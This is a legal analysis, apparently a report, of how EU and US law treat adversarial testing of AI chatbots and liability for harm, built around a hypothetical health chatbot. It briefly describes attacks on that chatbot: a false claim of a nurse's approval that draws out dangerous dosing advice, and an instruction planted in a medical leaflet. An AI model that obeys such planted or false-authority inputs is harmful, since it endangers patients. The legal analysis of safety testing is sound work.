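The delay could matter to the health-advice company. If it intends the chatbot to guide treatment, the chatbot may count as a medical device, and a medical device that needs approval from an outside body is also a high-risk AI system. Article 9 of the AI Act will then require the company to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate, but the company would have to choose one before it saw the results, which makes it harder to call whatever it measured acceptable. Article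 15 will also require protection against attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err.

Under the amended Article 25, if a company turns another supplier's AI system into a high-risk one, the supplier must tell that company about known failure modes and give it access for testing. This would help a small firm. But the supplier has no such duty if it clearly specifies that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious supplier might put that in every contract.

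The new ban on sexual images comes closer to setting a standard of care. It covers systems that could foreseeably generate such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. A provider could hardly demonstrate this without adversarial testing. But a tester who gets a system to produce child abuse material may be committing a crime, and the preamble exempts red teaming only where national law provides a defence.

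The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can now demand access to a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The experts behind the Code had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Developers release new models every few weeks, so officials will probably have to rely heavily on the companies' own reports.

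### Three American states and the developer's own plan

California, New York and Illinois instead let developers choose their own methods but require them to publish those methods. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and take account of national and international standards. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

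New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and Reuel and colleagues found that most published results lack similar detail. According to AI Frontiers, the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, while the maximum is now $1 million. The final law is closer to California's.

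A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of the three laws specifies how a developer must carry out adversarial testing. Legislators avoided fixing a method that might soon be obsolete, and published frameworks at least let outsiders compare what companies promise. But punishing developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer that promises 1,000 hours of red teaming and does 900 has probably broken California's law, whereas one that promises "appropriate" testing and does ten hours may not have. Audits will help more with the first developer, because an auditor can count hours but has no agreed measure of appropriate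 testing.

The health-advice company's revenue is far below the limit, and its patient's injury is far below the level of harm these laws address. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The California and New York laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general and don't give developers a defence against an injured person's claim.

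### The unpublished federal framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would begin using the framework. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and an executive order of 2 June had set the deadline for the framework.

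If the hacking exercises were published, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and they might help criminals. Those are reasons to keep the exercises secret, but not the definition of success, the number of attempts or the way testers report results. Publishing these details would have given other companies and courts a government example to compare with. The framework also measures what a model can do, so it would not show how well a chatbot resists a patient's false story.

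### Defective software under the Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its rules on compensation for injuries more thoroughly than its rules on testing. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies through national implementing laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether sold on a device or provided online, and this includes AI systems. It excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

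An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can be expected to use it, any effect of its continued learning and any relevant safety rules. If the heart patient used a chatbot covered by the directive, the court would ask how safe such a chatbot should be when somebody claims to have a nurse's approval. The outcome would not depend on whether one week of red teaming was reasonable for a small firm.

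The patient could also sue the larger developer if a defect in its model made the chatbot defective. If a stranger had planted the dangerous instruction in a medical leaflet, and a defect in the chatbot had contributed to the harm, the company could not reduce what it owed the patient by blaming the stranger.

The company's best argument may be that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing bad health advice was not a defective product. The column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot seems different, because the software generates the advice and its safeguards failed to stop a dangerous answer. But courts have not yet settled how to distinguish software from information.

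Test records matter because a patient with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The directive also fills some gaps in proof with presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

| What has happened or what the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
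| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
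| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

These rules make it risky for a company to hide a bad test result, but they are less effective against a company that never ran the test, because it has nothing to disclose. The patient would then have to rely on another presumption or hire an expert to test the chatbot, which may be difficult if the company has since changed it.

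Breaking one of the AI Act's safety requirements could lead a court to presume a defect, though probably not before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027 or August 2028. Meeting every requirement, however, is only evidence in the company's favour. The directive provides a defence for a defect that resulted from obeying the law, but this would not cover a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, because no testing rule requires it to do so.

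A manufacturer can also escape liability through the state-of-the-art defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is what was possible to know, so it doesn't help a company to show that its competitors tested just as little. The defence would almost certainly fail for the trick about the nurse, because a hospital pharmacist could have found it in a morning. It would be more likely to succeed for a completely new kind of attack. Even then, the relevant period includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a company that can update its chatbot would probably lose the defence once the attack became known. The directive lets countries exclude the defence in some circumstances.

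### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. The Commission put it forward in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's failure to take care had caused the AI system's output.

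This would have helped with causation, the weakest point in a case about inadequate testing. Fault claims in Europe now depend on national rules. The Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap but covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals. A hospital that lost money because of a faulty chatbot would need another basis for its claim.

### Proposals to reward certified testing

Several American laws and bills offer legal protection to companies that take specified precautions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from some injury claims if they complied with third-party standards, even if the legislature had not written those standards into law. Private bodies would certify the developers under state supervision. The RISE Act, a federal bill from the same year, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors use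 their systems, provided the developers publish information about the model and its design. Because the condition is disclosure, a developer that honestly described a weak test could still qualify.

By contrast, Rhode Island's S0358, as AI Frontiers describes it, would make a developer pay for some injuries to people who were not using the system, even if the developer had taken considerable care. It also includes a presumption that the AI had whatever mental state a human defendant would need for liability. Testing would reduce the developer's costs under such a law only by preventing injuries.

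Under Texas's 2025 AI statute, a company can avoid state penalties if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, but the protection applies only to enforcement by the attorney general, so it wouldn't stop the patient's negligence claim.

Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches is a closer model. It gives a business a defence against certain tort claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST or ISO. Security frameworks had been in use for years when Ohio passed the law. A legislature that copied it for adversarial testing today would have to choose among drafts, guidance and process standards that don't settle how to make the difficult measurements.

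### Older presumptions for vehicles and medicines

Legislatures differ widely on how much protection from liability a regulated product should receive. The US motor vehicle safety statute of 1966 expressly provides that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. The standard is a minimum, so a jury may still find that a careful manufacturer would have done more.

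A 2003 Texas law gives manufacturers more protection. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk that caused the harm, the court presumes that the manufacturer isn't liable for the product's design. The injured person can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the regulator. A separate presumption protects drug companies against claims of inadequate warnings if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the warnings they used.

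Michigan went further and gave drug companies close to complete immunity. From 1996, it treated a drug as neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if the FDA had approved it and the company had complied with that approval, with narrow exceptions such as fraud and bribery. The state repealed this protection with effect from 2024.

These protections depend on far more definite tests than any that exist for chatbots. In one federal crash test, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour, and the head-injury score calculated from the dummy's sensors must not exceed 700. The FDA reviews a medicine's clinical trials before anyone can sell it. AI companies mostly choose their own tests, and usually no regulator approves the result. A chatbot can also change after testing, whereas a pill's formula normally stays the same.

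### Whether testing should limit liability

The strongest argument for a safe harbour is that thorough testing can hurt a company in court. Suppose the health-advice company runs 5,000 attacks, records 40 dangerous answers and fixes 39 of them, and the remaining one injures a patient. The patient's lawyers will have a document proving that the company knew of the danger. A competitor that ran no attacks would have no such document, although it might look careless for not testing. Protecting companies that test and act on the results would reduce the incentive to avoid testing.

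A safe harbour would also make the law more predictable, so a small firm would know what to spend and an insurer could set a price. AI Frontiers argues that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in unintended ways. Courts are unlikely to provide predictability on their own. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions and expect courts to treat AI standards mainly as evidence unless legislation requires otherwise. Their sample is fairly small, but it suggests that companies hoping for firm protection from liability will need a statute.

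The main objection to a complete shield is that it removes the incentive to do more than it requires. Suppose one week of red teaming earns the protection, and a second week would cost $20,000 but prevent $100,000 of expected injuries. If there were no shield and injured patients always recovered their losses, the company would do the second week. With a complete shield, it would save the $20,000 and patients would bear the $100,000. A rebuttable presumption falls between the two. If patients could overcome it 30% of the time, the company would expect to pay $30,000 for skipping the second week, so testing would still be cheaper. At 10%, it would expect to pay only $10,000 and would probably skip the second week.

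Developers who can choose between private certifiers may prefer a lenient one. AI Frontiers warns of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. Certificates based on static test sets are especially prone to this. Lawsuits can force companies to reveal how they tested their systems, so a liability shield that ended cases early would cut off some of that information.

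A complete safe harbour therefore seems premature. Legislators don't yet have a test that measures safety well enough to justify taking away an injured person's claim. A narrow presumption is easier to defend, especially one that copies the conditions in Texas's product law. It could apply only to the risks and the version that the company tested, require adaptive attacks by qualified people, and lapse if the company hid results or ignored a known failure. The health-advice company might qualify for this presumption for the risks its testers had covered. The patient's lawyers could then try to rebut it by having a pharmacist test the same version of the chatbot for a morning.

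## What decided cases say about industry standards and reasonable care

If no statute protects the health-advice company from liability, a jury may have to decide whether a week of red teaming was reasonable care. No American rule specifies how much testing a chatbot needs, so the lawyers would have to argue from the danger, the cost of more testing and what other firms do. Judges have handled new technologies this way for well over a century, and their decisions show how far an industry standard can help either side.

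### The tugs without working radios

The best-known American decision on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last shelter before New York. A gale caught them off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each line sank with its cargo of coal.

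Four other tugs had taken shelter at the breakwater on 8 March, and three of their captains testified that they had heard radio forecasts of stronger winds. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard no such forecasts. Each had his own radio aboard, but neither worked properly. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and no statute required them on tugs of this kind.

Both courts that heard *The T.J. Hooper* held the tugs' owner liable, but they disagreed about whether carrying radios was customary. At trial, Judge Coxe (1931) cited a captain's testimony that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, and found the practice almost universal. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found no custom either way, since only one company equipped its own tugs and the rest left it to their crews. He held the owner liable anyway, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard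 will not excuse their omission". He reasoned that an adequate set cost little and warned of dangers that the crew could not learn about otherwise.

That line made the case famous, but the decision didn't depend on it, because some tugs did carry working radios. Hand's narrower reason was that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can agree with them and find the others too slack. This reason helps the patient more, because if one rival already has pharmacists attack its health chatbot before release, a jury could find that the company should have done the same, even if most firms don't. The company would answer that the benefit of a working radio was obvious, whereas another week of red teaming might find nothing.

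### Custom as evidence

Fifty years later, in *Trimarco v. Klein*, New York's highest court explained why custom matters. In July 1976 Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass door around his bathtub when it shattered and cut him severely. The door was made of ordinary glass but looked like safety glass. Judge Fuchsberg (1982) cited evidence that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathtub doors since the early 1950s. The landlord's manager agreed that landlords had customarily used them for new and replacement doors since at least 1965.

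The court held that this was enough for a jury to find the landlord negligent. A custom is persuasive because it reflects many people's experience, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the business a chance to learn about it. It doesn't have to be universal, but it must be "fairly well defined". The jury must also find the custom reasonable because, as Fuchsberg put it, customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". Likewise, a defendant's proof that it followed an accepted practice may establish due care.

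It is hard to find a well-enough defined custom for testing chatbots, because even the leading developers test in such different ways. Hurwitz and Lu add that much of the value of custom comes from accumulated learning, and there has been little time for that learning to build up around a new technology.

### The value of one more test

Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, turned the weighing of risks and precautions into algebra. The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called to two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept her afloat. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the size $L$ of the resulting injury, and the burden $B$ of adequate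 precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L.$$

Hand applied this idea cautiously. He decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour that the war had made unusually busy.

An extra test rarely removes a risk completely, so for a decision about testing, $P$ should be the *reduction* in probability that the test would bring. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the chatbot has a serious flaw in how it handles doses, and that such a flaw would do $60 million of harm over the product's life. A thorough test by pharmacists would cost $400,000. It would find the flaw half the time, and the company's fix would then work half the time, so the test would cut the risk by a quarter, from 4% to 3%. That reduction is worth $600,000, which is more than the test costs, so skipping the test looks negligent. If the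 test found the flaw only a quarter of the time, it would cut the risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $300,000, and skipping it would look reasonable.

These figures are invented, but a real dispute would have the same form. The test is worth its cost only if it finds the flaw more than a third of the time, and nobody can look that rate up. Suppose the patient's lawyers pay $4 million for ten separate teams to run the test on the same version of the chatbot, and five of them find the flaw. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%, so the result doesn't show that the rate is above a third. The result would also measure only how easily testers find the flaw that hurt this patient. When the company decided before release whether to run the test, it didn't know which flaw the chatbot had, if any.

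A standard test could make this much easier to settle. Researchers could plant known flaws in several chatbots, have different laboratories run the test, and publish how many flaws each laboratory found. Until they do, each side's expert can argue for whatever detection rate suits the client. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand wrote that judges could in theory estimate the probability from statistics, but that the statistics were never available.

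The formula also weakens the company's argument that it did enough for a firm of its size. The burden is the cost of the test, regardless of who pays, so a small budget is a weak excuse. A small firm could argue more convincingly that its chatbot can do less harm because it has few users.

### Why courts defer to doctors

Custom is only evidence of reasonable care for most defendants, but it largely defines reasonable care for doctors. Other doctors testify about what competent members of the profession do, and a doctor who did the same is usually not negligent. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple eye-pressure test for glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people that young, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. But the test was cheap and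 harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight. Few courts have followed the decision, although it fits Hand's formula well.

If courts treated software developers like doctors, the health-advice company could defend itself by showing that it had tested as much as other competent developers. Hurwitz and Lu think judges may be unwilling to treat developers this way because AI engineers are not a licensed, self-regulating profession.

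Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that the professional standard, under which courts defer to practitioners, makes sense where a service is essential, the risk of harm is severe and nobody can define a uniform duty of care. His argument doesn't depend on licences, and he had applied it before to ordinary software development. He thinks it fits AI less well, because society doesn't yet depend on AI and experts seem more likely to agree on how to build it. He would therefore start with strict liability. As AI became part of ordinary life, courts would apply the professional standard to matters of judgement, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts could agree on a baseline.

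If Choi is right, an agreed standard for adversarial testing would weaken the case for deferring to developers, because they could no longer say that experts disagree. Deferring to them today would help the health-advice company, since a week of testing may well fall within the wide range of what developers do, but it would leave patients relying on a custom that nobody has shown to be good.

### When a statute sets the level of care

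A legislature can take the question of reasonable care away from the jury. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself, or negligence per se. This doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred.

Courts take that condition seriously. A New York law required safety glass around bathtubs, but only for glass installed from July 1973, and Trimarco's door was older. The trial judge told the jury about the law but warned them that it did not apply to existing doors. Fuchsberg ordered a new trial solely because the jury had been told about the law, even though the evidence of custom was enough to support the verdict.

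The violation must also be relevant to whether the defendant was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor without a medical licence had injured a patient, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself show that he had treated her carelessly. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. Failing to publish one would break the law, but it similarly wouldn't show that the developer tested too little. California also wrote that law to prevent catastrophes, which makes it a poor basis for a claim about one overdose.

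A statute requiring clinical testers for every health chatbot, for example, would help the patient far more. It would be less help to a company that complied, because courts generally treat such requirements as a minimum, as Hurwitz and Lu explain.

### Promises to test

A company can create a legal duty for itself by volunteering to protect others. Under the general American rule on voluntary undertakings, anyone who does this must use reasonable care. An injured person usually has to show that carelessness in the undertaking increased the danger, or that somebody relied on the undertaking.

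Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2017 case in which a federal court in Kansas rejected such a claim against Syngenta, a seed company. The plaintiffs argued that Syngenta had undertaken to follow an industry policy, but they had suffered only financial losses. A sentence about "rigorous red teaming" on the health-advice company's website would probably not be enough either. The claim would be stronger if a hospital had stopped checking the chatbot's answers because the company promised that pharmacists would test every release.

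The patient hardly needs this rule to sue the company, which already owes its users a duty of care. The rule could matter more in a claim against an outside red-teaming firm that agreed to test the chatbot and did so carelessly, because that firm has no other dealings with patients.

### The survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and picked out 107 reported decisions that discuss the relevance of standards in some depth. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised each case. They then gave the summaries and detailed outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and produced a first draft of the survey and of the part about AI. Hurwitz revised the draft.

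They conclude that complying with a standard is almost never decisive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to lose a case. Standards mainly serve as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, what precautions were possible and what the industry knew. How much a standard counts depends on questions that recur across the cases:

| Question | How it came up in the survey | How it could come up for the patient |
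|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | Some courts admit standards in negligence cases but exclude them under strict liability | The patient may bring both kinds of claim |
| What is the standard supposed to prove? | In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a later standard helped show that a safer design had been possible | A red-teaming manual could show that longer tests were practical |
| Who wrote it? | In *Fayerweather v. Menard*, there were doubts about whether the committee was broad enough | Lawyers could ask how many AI companies helped to write it |
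| Whom does it address? | Some judges exclude workplace-safety rules in cases against manufacturers, because the rules bind employers | A guide for model developers may not cover a firm that adapts a model |
| When did it appear? | In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974 | A standard from 2027 would be weak evidence of what firms knew in 2026 |
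| Did the expert apply it? | In *Milanowicz v. Raymond*, the judge excluded an expert who listed standards without using them | The expert must connect the standard to this chatbot |
| Does a statute give it extra effect? | Some states presume that a product meeting certain standards is not defective | No such presumption yet exists for red teaming |

The survey is more useful for identifying these questions than for estimating how often courts reach each answer. Hurwitz and Lu don't say in how many of the 107 cases a standard was decisive, and they describe the sample as too limited for statistical analysis. Reported decisions also leave out most settlements. Many of the examples concern ladders, lifts and other machinery covered by standards that engineers had used for years.

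The article also contains mistakes. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T.J. Hooper*, but the opinion doesn't contain it. Another seems to combine two separate cases under one name. Hurwitz asked ChatGPT whether it was making things up, but that check was clearly not enough. The main conclusion is still credible, because it agrees with what judges wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* and *Trimarco*.

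### Compliance in design-defect cases

Courts disagree most sharply about standards when the injured person claims that a product's design was defective. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer may not be able to tell the jury that its product met every relevant standard. Hurwitz and Lu quote the state Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), a case about a mobile scaffold, as treating such evidence as inadmissible when the jury weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. According to the opinion, "Compliance evidence does not prove any characteristic of the product." Instead, it draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct, which matters in negligence but not in strict liability.

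California takes a middle position. *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) concerned a pickup truck that didn't have electronic stability control as standard equipment. The state's Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to show that Toyota had behaved as reasonably as its competitors. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a jury may consider compliance with a safety statute or regulation, but compliance doesn't rule out a defect.

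Under the Pennsylvania view, a judge might exclude evidence that a company followed a process standard, such as the ones ISO and IEC are writing, because it describes the company's conduct. This could apply to a certificate showing that the health-advice company planned and documented its red teaming. A measured failure rate seems easier to admit because it describes the chatbot itself. If other states adopted this view, developers would have more reason to want standards for measurement.

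### Experts without an agreed method

Jurors can't assess a red team's work unaided, so both sides would call experts, and the judge would first decide whether the jury may hear them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that a judge may consider:

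- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards controlling how people use it
- whether specialists generally accept it

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this approach to engineers and other technical experts. Some state courts look mainly at general acceptance.

Red teaming does badly on several of these factors because it has no known error rate and few standards govern it. That doesn't automatically exclude an expert's testimony, since judges can weigh the factors flexibly. Hurwitz and Lu found that failing to cite a standard often affects how much weight the testimony deserves, rather than whether the jury hears it. In some cases, judges let an expert borrow a similar standard when none fitted exactly. But an expert who offers only a personal view is vulnerable.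 Hurwitz and Lu cite *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), in which a plaintiff lost without a trial because the expert had only an opinion that the standards should have been higher.

So the patient's expert can't simply assert that any competent tester would have tried a false claim of medical approval within the first hour. The expert would do better to give the version of the chatbot that was on sale to 20 pharmacists who know nothing about the accident, and ask them to look for dangerous advice. If 15 of them try such a claim within an hour, the jury has a result that the company's expert can try to reproduce. The company could run the same experiment with software engineers and argue that they are the fairer comparison. Both experiments need an exact copy of the old chatbot, which the company may not have kept.

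Judges can also exclude a standard itself if it would mislead the jury much more than it would help. This is a real danger when a document carries the NIST or ISO name, because jurors may mistake voluntary advice for law.

### What the lack of a standard changes

A missing testing standard affects the elements of negligence very differently:

| Element | What the patient must prove | Effect of having no testing standard |
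|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take reasonable care not to injure its users | Very little, because the duty comes from the foreseeable risk of physical harm |
| Breach | A week of red teaming was less than reasonable care | The patient has no benchmark that the company missed, and the company has none that it met |
| Causation | Reasonable testing would probably have prevented the overdose | The patient must first define the missing test and then prove what it would have found |

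The uncertainty makes breach harder for both sides to argue. The patient has to build a benchmark from expert opinion and limited evidence about other firms, which is expensive. The company can't settle the question by producing a certificate, and a jury that has just heard about a poisoning may find one week of testing very short.

Without an outside standard, the company's own documents matter more. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a criminal case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, a truck without a working reversing alarm had killed a police officer in Massachusetts. The company's safety policy required alarms, and the state's highest court accepted the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence. If the health-advice company's test plan called for two weeks of testing and a pharmacist, the patient's lawyers would show it to the jury. But an internal policy doesn't set the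 legal standard, and the company could argue that its plan went beyond what reasonable care required.

Changes made after the accident are harder to use as evidence. If the company begins to hire pharmacists, federal evidence rules bar the patient from offering this to prove negligence. The judge may still admit it to show that testing by pharmacists was feasible, if the company denies that it was.

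Lawsuits may eventually help create the industry custom that is now missing. Hurwitz and Lu recount that American courts began to accept X-ray images as evidence in the late 1890s, despite objections from doctors who thought juries would trust them too much. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. A few verdicts against companies that couldn't produce red-teaming records might have a similar effect, although companies could respond by keeping better records without improving their tests.

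Causation is probably the patient's biggest problem, because nobody has a record of what a missing test would have found. It was unusually easy to prove in *The T.J. Hooper*, where everyone knew what the missed forecasts had said. Four tugs had taken shelter, and the captain of the *Montrose* admitted to Coxe that he "certainly would have gone into Breakwater" too if he had heard the forecasts.

In the invented example of the $400,000 test, a patient could prove carelessness and still lose. Skipping the test looked negligent when it had a 50% chance of finding the flaw and the fix had a 50% chance of working. But the test would then have had only a 25% chance of preventing the overdose, which would probably have happened anyway. To prove causation, the patient would need higher odds, such as an 80% chance of finding the flaw and a 70% chance of fixing it, which give a 56% chance of preventing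 the overdose. Many states let patients in medical cases recover something for a lost chance of a better outcome, but courts rarely extend this to other kinds of negligence.

An agreed test would also help here by settling which test the company should have run. Lawyers could then run it on the old version and see how often it exposed the flaw.

### Whether voluntary frameworks already have legal force

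Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in the United States through tort law. Their main example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to identifying and managing AI risks. They reason that courts look at reasonable practice rather than common practice, and they cite the tug case as precedent.

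The tug case is weak support for this. Nobody had written a voluntary standard for radios on tugs, so the decision shows that a court can require a precaution without any standard. Kierans and colleagues also describe sailing without a radio as common practice, whereas Coxe found that nearly every tug had one and Hand found no custom at all. The principle that a court can demand more than custom also allows it to demand more than NIST recommends.

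They are right in a weaker sense, and elsewhere they speak only of "potential legal weight". A framework can influence a verdict as evidence that a danger was foreseeable or a precaution practical. But a framework that leaves almost everything to the company's discretion is hard to violate, and the health-advice company could plausibly say that it had followed NIST's advice. A document that required at least one tester with clinical knowledge would be far more damaging to the company, even though it would also be voluntary.

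Conversely, jurors may give a vague framework too much weight in the company's favour. Hurwitz and Lu expect that courts may be tempted to treat a well-known framework as good enough, because the alternative is an open-ended inquiry into what was reasonable. A framework could then protect companies even though no legislature had decided that it should.

### How English law differs

English judges usually decide negligence cases without a jury and give written reasons, so a ruling on how much testing was reasonable could guide later developers more clearly than a jury's verdict. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, and courts have applied the same test to other skilled occupations. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) lets a judge reject a professional practice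 that has no logical basis. To rely on *Bolam*, a developer would first have to find a responsible body of professional opinion that accepts one week of testing as enough.

English law has no direct equivalent of negligence per se. Breaking a statute gives an injured person a separate claim only if Parliament intended one, though the breach may still be evidence of negligence.

Causation would be just as difficult for the patient to prove. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy injured his hip falling from a tree, and a hospital carelessly failed to diagnose the injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the disability, because he would probably have developed it anyway. A patient would lose for the same reason if they could prove only that a better test had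 a 25% chance of preventing the overdose.

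## What AI lawsuits allege about testing

People have sued AI developers over injuries, and some of these suits are partly about testing. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers give their version of events. The complaint is good evidence of how lawyers attack a company's testing, but it doesn't prove what the company did. None of the suits against OpenAI described below appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

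### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that represents the family, says the claims include wrongful death, strict product liability, negligence and negligence per se.

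The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but its *Order* (2025) let most of it continue. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and therefore outside product liability. The judge reasoned that courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, but that an app's design is different. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots wrote, and also that the app didn't check users' ages, imitated human mannerisms and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product "so far as" her claims arose from design defects like these, rather than from ideas or expressions within the app.

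This distinction is awkward for adversarial testing because red teams mostly find bad answers. If the health-advice chatbot gives a dangerous dose, the company can argue that the dose is information, while the patient can argue that the failure to refuse is a software defect. A test report would help the patient more if it traced the answer to a missing or broken safeguard.

On negligence, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The negligence per se claim also survived, but it relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children and did not concern testing.

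The closest thing to a testing benchmark in the case was Google's decision not to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA. According to the complaint, the founders wanted to release it while they worked at Google, but the company refused in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge found this history supported an inference that Google had "actual knowledge" that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Google could not yet offer evidence of anything it had done since 2021 to correct the problem.

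Google said it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had not designed or managed the app, Futurism reported. Character.AI pointed to its recent safety updates and planned to keep defending the case, but in January 2026 news reports described a settlement. Hurwitz and Lu note that the terms were undisclosed and that the settlement still needed court approval. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had been tested enough.

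Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the approach they have taken to social media design. That is a lot to conclude from one trial judge's preliminary order, which other courts don't have to follow.

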